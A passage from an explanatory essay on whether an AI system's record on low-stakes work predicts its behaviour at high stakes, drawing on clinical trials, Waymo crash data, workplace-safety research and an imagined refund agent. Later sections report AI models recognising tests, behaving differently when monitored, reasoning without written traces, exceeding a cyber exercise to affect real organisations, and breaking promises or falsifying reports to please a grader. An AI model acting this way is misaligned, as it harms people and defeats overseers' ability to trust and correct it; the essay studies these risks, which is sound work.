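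The evidence on patients' health was weak. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no outcome data. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so.

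### A later trial that followed patients

A second trial of almost the same tool followed nearly all its patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (published June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

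Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

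An expert panel again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. Either the benefit to patients was too small for this trial to detect, or the records improved more than the care did. There may also have been little for the tool to improve, because Penda already audited its clinicians' work.

The trial also shows that requiring a person's approval can block an AI's good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28%. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers stop will overlook the good advice they block. Physicians in the Pakistani trial of automation bias had the opposite problem, since flawed advice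 lowered their scores.

### Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), a review rather than a trial, examines the case for letting software clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In the studies it cites, software could detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but only by flagging so many normal ones that it correctly cleared just 28–67% of them.

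At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, the software would clear about 2,500 to 6,000 normal ones and up to ten abnormal ones. Radiologists would still read the other 40–75%.

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists check a random selection of cleared X-rays, because nobody would otherwise see them. As in the earlier examples, a 5% check would probably miss all ten abnormal ones. They also point out that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays may become less sure what normal looks like. Even a correct "normal" result can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. UK rules currently require a person to sign off each report, so hospitals there can't legally use the scheme.

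*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a prospective trial of 900 people in which software screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's check. The software detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have with human review.

### Whether starting small makes later use safer

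None of these trials compares staged deployment with immediate deployment. Penda introduced its tool in stages, starting with a version that gave advice only on request. It audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a harmful-advice rate of up to about 3%. Penda then gave an automatic version to half its clinicians. No group of clinics skipped the early steps, so nobody can tell whether those steps prevented harm.

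There is good reason to expect staging to help, because faults can surface while they are easy to fix and staff can learn where the system tends to go wrong. But months of reliable work on easy tasks may make reviewers complacent just before the system moves to tasks where errors are dangerous. Staging could therefore help or hurt, so it is worth testing.

### A trial that could test it

Imagine 100 clinics that plan to use the same AI system to renew prescriptions, including high-severity drugs such as blood thinners. A trial could work like this:

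1. Researchers randomly assign 50 clinics to staged rollout and 50 to immediate rollout. They assign whole clinics because colleagues pick up each other's habits.
2. For six months, the staged clinics use the system only for low-severity drugs, under a written promotion rule. The other clinics work without it.
3. In month seven, both groups start using it for high-severity drugs, and the immediate group starts on low-severity ones too. A physician approves every high-severity renewal in both groups. Because they start on the same day, a change in guidelines or a bad flu season affects both.
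4. For the next six months, independent physicians check a random sample of high-severity renewals against patients' full records, without knowing which group a clinic is in. The main outcome is the share with a serious error that the clinic's own physician didn't catch.
5. The researchers keep every clinic in its original group, even if the system fails the promotion test there. Otherwise the staged group could look safer only because its worst clinics had dropped out.

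The researchers should also compare total harm over the whole year, because delaying a useful system has costs of its own.

A standard formula gives the number of renewals to check in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates under immediate and staged rollout:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for patients of the same clinician resembling one another by increasing their sample by half, and for losing 10% of patients. With the same allowances and 90 renewals per clinic, the totals are roughly:

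| Serious errors, immediate rollout | Serious errors, staged rollout | Renewals to check | Clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,700 | 86 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 | 400 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 78,000 | 870 |

A trial with 100 clinics could detect a halving of a 2% error rate, but not a much smaller reduction. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients to detect the same halving. Checking more renewals at the same clinics would help less than adding clinics, because cases from one clinic tend to be alike.

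The hardest problem arises if the staged clinics discover a dangerous fault, because the researchers couldn't ethically withhold the fix from the other clinics. Once both groups had the fix, the immediate group would benefit from the staged group's experience, so the trial would underestimate the value of staging. It would still measure the effect on staff, who would have six months' experience with the system in one group and none in the other.

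Planted errors would make that part much easier to test. If reviewers catch 60% of planted high-severity errors in one group and 75% in the other, about 500 planted errors would be enough to detect the difference. An organisation with many branches could run such a test during an ordinary rollout.

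## When results on minor errors predict major ones

Until someone runs such a trial, an organisation that wants to move a system to more dangerous tasks has to judge how much its record on safer ones is worth. That depends on how well five conditions hold:

1. Minor and major failures have the same causes. If the imaginary customer-service agent sometimes misreads a customer number, the mistake can spoil a $40 refund or a $4,000 one, so small refunds would expose it. They wouldn't expose a fault that arises only with large payments, such as skipping a second signature.
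2. The inputs are alike. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, close to its average for all cities, so its record elsewhere was a good guide to Atlanta's streets. It was a poor guide to Atlanta's floods, which led the company to suspend service there, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).
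3. The more dangerous task is no harder. Renewing a blood-pressure tablet for 90 days takes much the same judgment as renewing it for 30, although an error lasts three times as long. Diagnosing a new infection takes a different kind of judgment.
4. The same version runs. A hospital that freezes a model after its silent trial can rely on the results. Anthropic's early tests of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode went out of date when the company strengthened it.
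5. People supervise in the same way. If Utah adds a drug to Doctronic's list while physicians still approve every renewal, they can catch errors on the new drug as they did on the old ones. A car's record with a safety driver, by contrast, says little about the car alone. Waymo's researchers leave out crashes with a person at the wheel because they can't easily separate the software's contribution from the person's.

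Shared causes are the hardest of these to check, and specialists in workplace safety have argued about them since the 1930s.

### Heinrich's triangle

In a 1931 book, the American safety specialist Herbert Heinrich claimed that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that the ratio is steady and that minor and severe accidents have the same causes. If so, a company could prevent deaths by preventing small accidents, and measure its progress by counting them.

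But even a steady ratio wouldn't prove shared causes. Suppose a factory has 29 cut fingers and one fatal fall from the roof every year. Gloves might halve the cuts, but they wouldn't make the roof any safer.

Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his figures. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. They examined whether a mine with more incidents in one year had higher odds of a death in the next:

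| Each additional incident in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year multiply by | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The middle column partly reflects mine size, since a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. After the researchers controlled for size and for other incidents, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

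Mining incidents without injury still predicted major accidents, though only slightly. This may be because mines don't have to report every harmless slip. The incidents they must report include roof falls, fires and explosions, any of which could have killed someone. A roof fall that hits nobody is much more like a fatal roof fall than a sprained wrist is.

The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore defined severity. In the table, injuries that caused no lost workdays raised the odds of a death more than injuries that did, the opposite of what a triangle would predict. The pattern was more orderly when they grouped mines by total workdays lost or restricted. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds of a year with a death were 2.7 times as high for mines with more than 100 such days as for mines with none. Mines with 1–16 days had no clear increase.

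Other studies are also evidence against a fixed law. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data and found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths. The research followed a decade in which construction injuries fell without a matching fall in deaths, according to ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that the two groups differed in type and contributing factors.

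A low count of minor accidents can be a bad sign. *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* discusses why US states with fewer non-fatal injuries might have more deaths. One possibility is that employers and regulators learn less about the dangers when workers file fewer injury claims. Similarly, an AI system may seem to make few small errors because nobody records them.

The evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found consistent causes across minor and severe events, and several that found some kind of proportional ratio. Heinrich's defenders add that he was comparing similar accidents and never meant that preventing trips on the stairs would prevent explosions. The idea is sensible when restricted to similar accidents, but then a manager can't use the total number of small errors to forecast disasters.

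### Near misses on the road

Like anyone who supervises a reliable system, traffic researchers see few serious failures. A dangerous junction may go years without a crash, so they count near misses. Two common measures are hard braking and time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds.

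A near-miss measure is useful only if it predicts crashes. To check this, researchers count near misses and crashes on many stretches of road and see whether those with more near misses, for a given amount of traffic, also have more crashes. They should then repeat the comparison on roads they didn't use to set the threshold for a near miss.

*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) uses crash data to validate hard braking as a measure of crash risk. In its case study, two freeway ramps in the San Francisco Bay Area lie about 100 metres apart, so drivers joining the freeway have to cross the path of drivers leaving it. The site had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways. A single site with a known crash problem can't establish the general relationship, but it shows why the measure could work, since the same hurried lane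 changes cause both the braking and the crashes.

Hard braking can't reveal a danger that the driver never notices. The Uber car in Tempe didn't brake hard before it killed Elaine Herzberg, and a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus doesn't either. Even though researchers have validated hard braking as a measure for human drivers, it may also fail for software, which can brake hard for a harmless plastic bag.

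*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes another kind of near miss, in which a safety driver took over and Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. Among all the real and simulated crashes, Waymo's car rear-ended another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver had cut in and immediately braked. Later crash data support this finding, since driverless Waymo cars have rarely rear-ended anyone.

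Similarly, the company with the customer-service agent could count how often the agent opens the wrong customer's record and then corrects itself. If weeks with more of these slips also have more wrong refunds, the slips are a useful warning. They would also be a warning of wrong account closures, but only those in which the agent picks the wrong customer.

### What Waymo's minor crashes predicted

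Waymo's figures are a good test of whether results on minor errors predict major ones, because the company has published them at several stages. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.1 million rider-only miles. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the estimated 2.80 for human drivers in the same places.

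The 0.41 figure came from three crashes, all with minor injuries, and the researchers said they could not draw conclusions about serious injuries or deaths. Waymo now estimates that human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have a 22% chance of covering 7.1 million miles without one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) gave the first clear result on serious injuries, at 56.7 million miles.

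By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (about 183 instead of about 1,024) and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death (three instead of about 58). The early data on minor injuries had therefore correctly suggested that serious crashes would also be less frequent, but they understated the improvement.

The figures also contradict an accident triangle with a fixed ratio of minor to serious crashes. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has had 61. Only three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were serious. At the human ratio, about ten would have been, and the probability of three or fewer would be below 1%.

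Most of the explanation probably lies in the kinds of crash that Waymo avoids:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| All types, including others | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

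Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the total for human drivers but 48% of Waymo's. On city streets, they tend to cause milder injuries than side-impact or pedestrian crashes. Waymo has therefore eliminated most of the crashes likely to cause serious injuries, and many of those that remain cause minor ones, such as a sore neck.

By a rough calculation, the mix of crash types could explain anything from a little under half of the gap to all of it. Suppose 1% of front-to-rear injury crashes are serious and 6.6% of all others are, which fits the human total of 58 serious crashes. Waymo's mix would then produce about seven, a reduction of 88%. If all serious crashes instead came from the intersection, pedestrian and single-vehicle groups, at the same rate in each, Waymo would have two or three. Waymo's three actual serious crashes are too few to measure the effect directly.

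Waymo's cars may do less well in front-to-rear crashes because other drivers cause most of them. Better software can more easily prevent a car from hitting others than from being hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes reported by all US operators of self-driving cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

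A different system could have the opposite pattern. Suppose its cars avoided every front-to-rear and secondary crash but had 10% more injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. Injury crashes would fall by 18% overall, but one of the most dangerous kinds would become more common.

### How far to trust Waymo's comparison

Waymo publishes the comparison itself, though outsiders can download the data and check the calculations. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to assess deaths separately. Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, but not the serious injury rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, and the gap between the two results would be wider.

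The figures combine many software releases, so a bad release could go unnoticed. If one made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for a week, it would add about one serious-injury crash at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week. The overall reduction would fall only from 95% to 93%.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies. To match the human data, they judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven of Waymo's 64 crashes, but even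 if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo would still have had about 72% fewer injury crashes.

The check relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions the company wrote, and like Waymo's comparison, it excludes freeways. It gives no separate rate for serious injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin, although the Austin figure comes from only two crashes. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can check them the same way, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

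Empty cars account for some of the difference in severity. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

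Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on ordinary streets than human drivers do. They are much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 95%, because it depends on three crashes.

### Cancers that were easy to find

Waymo's record on serious crashes was better than its record on minor ones suggested. In breast screening, results on easier cases have instead overstated how well software does on harder ones. A newer version of the MASAI trial's software gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only about 45% of the interval cancers that radiologists had missed.

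A hospital that tested the software only on cancers it had already found would expect it to miss 65 in every 1,000. But the software would miss about 550 in every 1,000 interval cancers. Testing it on more of the easy cases would make the hospital more confident in its estimate without bringing that estimate closer to the miss rate for interval cancers.

The comparison is a little harsh, because no reader could have found some of the interval cancers. But people often build test sets from the cases they recognised, which leaves out the ones they missed. A company that tests its agent only on frauds its staff caught will learn little about how the agent handles the frauds they missed.

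### May the refund agent close accounts?

Suppose the customer-service agent has paid 5,000 refunds of up to $40. Staff approved each one beforehand and found no serious errors. The company now wants the agent to close and delete about 100 business accounts a month, and each mistake would cost $50,000.

If reviewers catch half of the serious errors, the record is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.12% (3 ÷ 2,500). Even if that rate applied to closures, errors in them could cost the company up to $6,000 a month on average. Whether it applies depends on the conditions for transfer.

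Refunds and closures share only some causes of failure. The company could look up its own past mistakes to see how many. Say staff have wrongly closed 40 accounts out of 4,000:

| Why staff closed the wrong account | Cases | Could refunds expose the same fault? |
|---|---|---|
| They picked the wrong customer | 12 | Yes |
| The person asking had no authority to close it | 15 | No |
| The customer only wanted to pause the service | 13 | No |

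The agent's refund record is evidence about 12 of the 40 cases. If the agent never picks the wrong customer but otherwise makes as many mistakes as staff, it will wrongly close 0.7% of accounts, nearly six times the limit from the refund record. Those errors would cost about $35,000 a month.

The inputs also differ. A refund request usually comes with an order number and an amount. A request to close an account may come in a long email from someone who has just left the customer's company, or from a fraudster who wants to destroy evidence. If few of the 5,000 refunds went to business customers, the agent has little experience with the people it would now be dealing with.

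Closing an account is also harder than issuing a refund, which only requires the agent to check an order against a short policy. Before closing an account, the agent has to work out who may speak for the customer, read the contract, and ask whether anyone still needs the data. Its record on refunds doesn't show that it asks good questions.

The agent's version will change, because closing accounts requires a new tool and new instructions. The company can replay the old refunds to check that the agent still handles them correctly, but that won't test the new tool.

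Supervision is the one condition the company can meet just by choosing to. If staff approve every closure before it takes effect, they can stop some of the agent's mistakes, as they could with refunds. They will need different information on the screen, such as the contract and the name of the account's owner, and the company should plant errors in closures to measure again how many the staff catch. If the company planned to drop prior review because the refunds went well, the supervision condition would fail too.

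The 5,000 refunds therefore don't justify letting the agent close accounts by itself, but they are a good reason to let it begin learning the task. It could first run in shadow mode on closure requests that staff are handling, then prepare closures for a person to approve, beginning with accounts that hold no data.

Most of the agent's record would carry over if the company raised the refund limit from $40 to $60, because the causes of failure, the customers, the difficulty of the task, the software and the reviewers would all stay nearly the same. The company would still be assuming that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises that more is at stake.

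## When the system can tell that the stakes have changed

Ordinary software doesn't react to the stakes unless someone programs it to. A program that checks order numbers treats a $40 refund and a $40,000 one the same way. An agent built on a large language model takes in the amount, the customer's emails and the descriptions of its own tools, so it may detect what an action could achieve and change its behaviour. Its record on small refunds might then be a poor guide to how it will handle large ones, even if the task, the kinds of input and the software stay the same.

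An agent's behaviour could improve when the stakes rise. People usually take more care over a large payment, and a model trained on human writing may do so too. But a company that has only watched its agent make small payments can't tell whether the agent will behave better, worse or the same with large ones.

### Why learning on the job works when little is at stake

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can be catastrophic. Christiano treats these as two halves of the problem of making AI do what people intend, and says he can't define the second half as precisely.

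In the low-stakes half, supervised learning on the job is enough. With the imaginary customer-service agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent decides real refund requests, and reviewers mark the decisions that were wrong.
2. Engineers retrain the agent on those corrections, so it makes fewer such mistakes.
3. Something changes, such as the rules for sale items, and the agent does badly on the new cases for a while.
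4. Reviewers correct those cases too, and the next round of training includes them.
5. Each mistake costs at most $40, so the agent can learn from all of them without doing much damage.

The agent can learn from each kind of difficult case after it turns up, so nobody has to predict them. It also doesn't matter much why the agent behaves well, because reviewers will notice if it stops and engineers can retrain it.

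Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before engineers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. He argues that retraining can keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people intend, below a fixed multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

The limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions raise it only tenfold. If the limit were $4,000 for the first 10,000 refunds, or 40 cents per refund, it would be $40,000 for a million refunds, or 4 cents per refund.

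Mathematicians have proved limits like this only for simpler kinds of learning. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't prove it. The argument also depends on reviewers being able to recognise a bad decision. He accepts that a situation could get worse in thousands of tiny steps that people don't understand, much as an agent could reject slightly too many claims from customers who write in their second language.

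The formula is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system could do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake. At 10,000 refunds a month, an agent that got every one wrong would lose about $92,000 between weekly retrainings. A later note on Christiano's idea, *low vs high stakes alignment*, assumes a delay of one to three months, and a three-month delay would raise the loss to $1.2 million. Whether a stream of small decisions is low-stakes can therefore depend on how quickly the company corrects its agent.

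### Why it fails when one decision can be catastrophic

Now suppose the agent can also delete the company's main database and its backups, which would destroy a business worth $10 million. Learning from mistakes no longer helps, because after the first such mistake there would be no company left to use the retrained agent. In the formula, ρ is now $10 million, so the limit is more than the company is worth.

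Training on refunds beforehand doesn't solve this either. One agent might follow the company's wishes whatever the stakes, while another follows them only when little is at stake. Both make the same decisions about refunds, so reviewers give them the same corrections and their records are identical, however many refunds they handle.

### A real task can still look unimportant

An agent might notice whether the situation is an artificial test, and it might separately notice how much harm its action could do.

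| | Little at stake | A great deal at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Artificial** | A practice refund for an invented customer | A simulated database that the agent could delete |
| **Real** | A $40 refund | A customer's only copy of its records |

The company most needs to know how the agent will treat the only copy of the customer's records. A simulated database can present similar stakes, but the agent may recognise it as a test. Real refunds avoid that problem, which is an advantage of staged deployment over laboratory tests. But the agent can still tell that the stakes of a $40 refund are low, even though the refund is real.

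The precautions of the first stage make the low stakes even more obvious to the agent. An agent with a $40 spending cap, no deletion tool and a person approving every action can infer that it couldn't do much damage if it tried. When the company moves the agent to the next stage, it may raise the cap, add the tool and remove the reviewer all at once. Making these changes one at a time, and removing the reviewer last, would be safer because staff could see how the agent behaves with more at stake while they can still stop it.

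Testing an agent on both real low-stakes tasks and simulated high-stakes ones gives better evidence than either kind of test alone. It would still miss an agent that behaves badly only when a situation is both real and high-stakes, although such an agent would have to recognise both conditions reliably.

Models also do not always recognise that real work is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and deliberately allowed it to access the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often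 concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons.

### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

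The model was right, but the 96% doesn't show how well it can tell tests from real work. If it also suspected a test in 95% of real jobs, it could hardly tell the two apart. If it suspected a test in only 1% of real jobs, it would be very good at telling them apart, and its test results would be much harder to trust.

According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic looked for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The company used tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared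 with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

The model didn't necessarily behave better in 43% of the tests than it would have in real life, since the choice might have been harmless, such as mentioning that the scenario seemed artificial. The post credits Anthropic with acknowledging that this awareness lowers its confidence in the results, but criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

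Developers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its suspicions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the figure was at most six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also consider whether it is being tested and leave no written trace. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

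Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or had detected that they were in a test.

All these figures are about recognizing tests, not stakes. They make it plausible that a model could also tell a trivial task from a dangerous one, which is often easier because the task itself makes the stakes clear. They don't show that the model would behave worse on the dangerous task.

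### Models that aim to please their grader

A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests one reason a model might behave well only under supervision. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

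Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learned the reverse.
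3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They compared the results. If each copy used the style it believed the grader rewarded, the model was siding with the grader over its developer.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise that a preference stated in its instructions was a test. They chose quotation marks because both kinds work equally well.

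They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. This is how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts:

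| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% shows how much the late version's honesty depended on what the model believed the grader wanted. The 9% alone could make that version look like the most honest one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

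The results come from unfinished versions of one model on mostly programming tasks, so they don't show that products on sale behave this way. The rise was smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers checked their method by training other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users.

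The experiment also varied what the models believed about rewards, not how much was at stake or whether anyone was checking. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that follows its grader may behave unpredictably when nobody is grading it or when the grader no longer has influence over it. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, an agent that optimises only for its reviewers' approval does little harm, provided they can recognise good work and keep checking it. The danger comes when the company promotes the agent and checks it less because reviewers approved of its earlier work.

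### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers face a similar problem when they judge whether a model is safe to use. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The report distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations. An agent that behaved badly only when the stakes were high would have the second kind. Anthropic lists two relevant weaknesses in its argument: models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent problems may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

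METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

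The review also has limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

Their reasoning matters for any staged scheme. A system can have a clean record because it was unwilling to do serious harm or because it was unable to. If it was unable to, the record loses its value when a more capable model replaces the old one. Permission limits also work by making harm impossible, but a company can keep those limits when it upgrades the model.

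### Most known failures look like mistakes

The failures observed so far mostly look like carelessness or misunderstanding, not good behaviour that stops when the stakes rise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents involving misconfigured tests.

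Supervised work is a good way to expose this kind of fault. An agent that ignores evidence to finish a task will probably do the same with refunds, for example by paying a claim despite a note that the customer has already received the money. A reviewer who reads the note can catch the mistake while it costs only $40.

Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that misunderstanding explains all harmful behaviour in tests. In their simulations, Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attacks would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company should do the same if its agent misbehaves in a trial.

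People are also more likely to find careless failures than hidden ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as serious as the four it knew about. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it was a thorough check only for incidents of that kind.

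A long record can still rule out a lot. Imagine 100 agents that look equally good at the start, and suppose reviewers catch every serious error:

| Kind of agent | Number at the start | Number still expected to have a clean record after 500 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable whatever the stakes | 90 | 90 |
| Makes a serious error in 1% of all cases | 5 | 0.03 |
| Reliable only when little is at stake | 5 | 5 |

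The 500 refunds screen out almost all of the careless agents but none of the agents that are reliable only at low stakes, so the share of the latter rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%.

The table's figures hold only if those agents never misjudge the stakes. If they mistook a small refund for something important in one case in 200, and then behaved badly, each would have only an 8% chance of completing 500 refunds without a serious error (0.995⁵⁰⁰), so on average about 0.4 of the five would remain. If staff also approve refunds of up to $4,000, they will catch an agent whose behaviour changes at $1,000. To keep a clean record, an agent would have to behave well in every case up to the largest it has handled, and judge the stakes correctly almost every time.

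### Evidence that could settle more

A company can test whether the stakes affect its agent's behaviour by running it in shadow mode on matched requests that differ mainly in the amount, such as $40 and $4,000, and comparing the error rates. By the formula in the section on controlled trials, it would need about 2,300 independent requests of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. The comparison wouldn't reveal a change that happens only at much higher stakes, or only when the agent has evidence that its decision will take effect.

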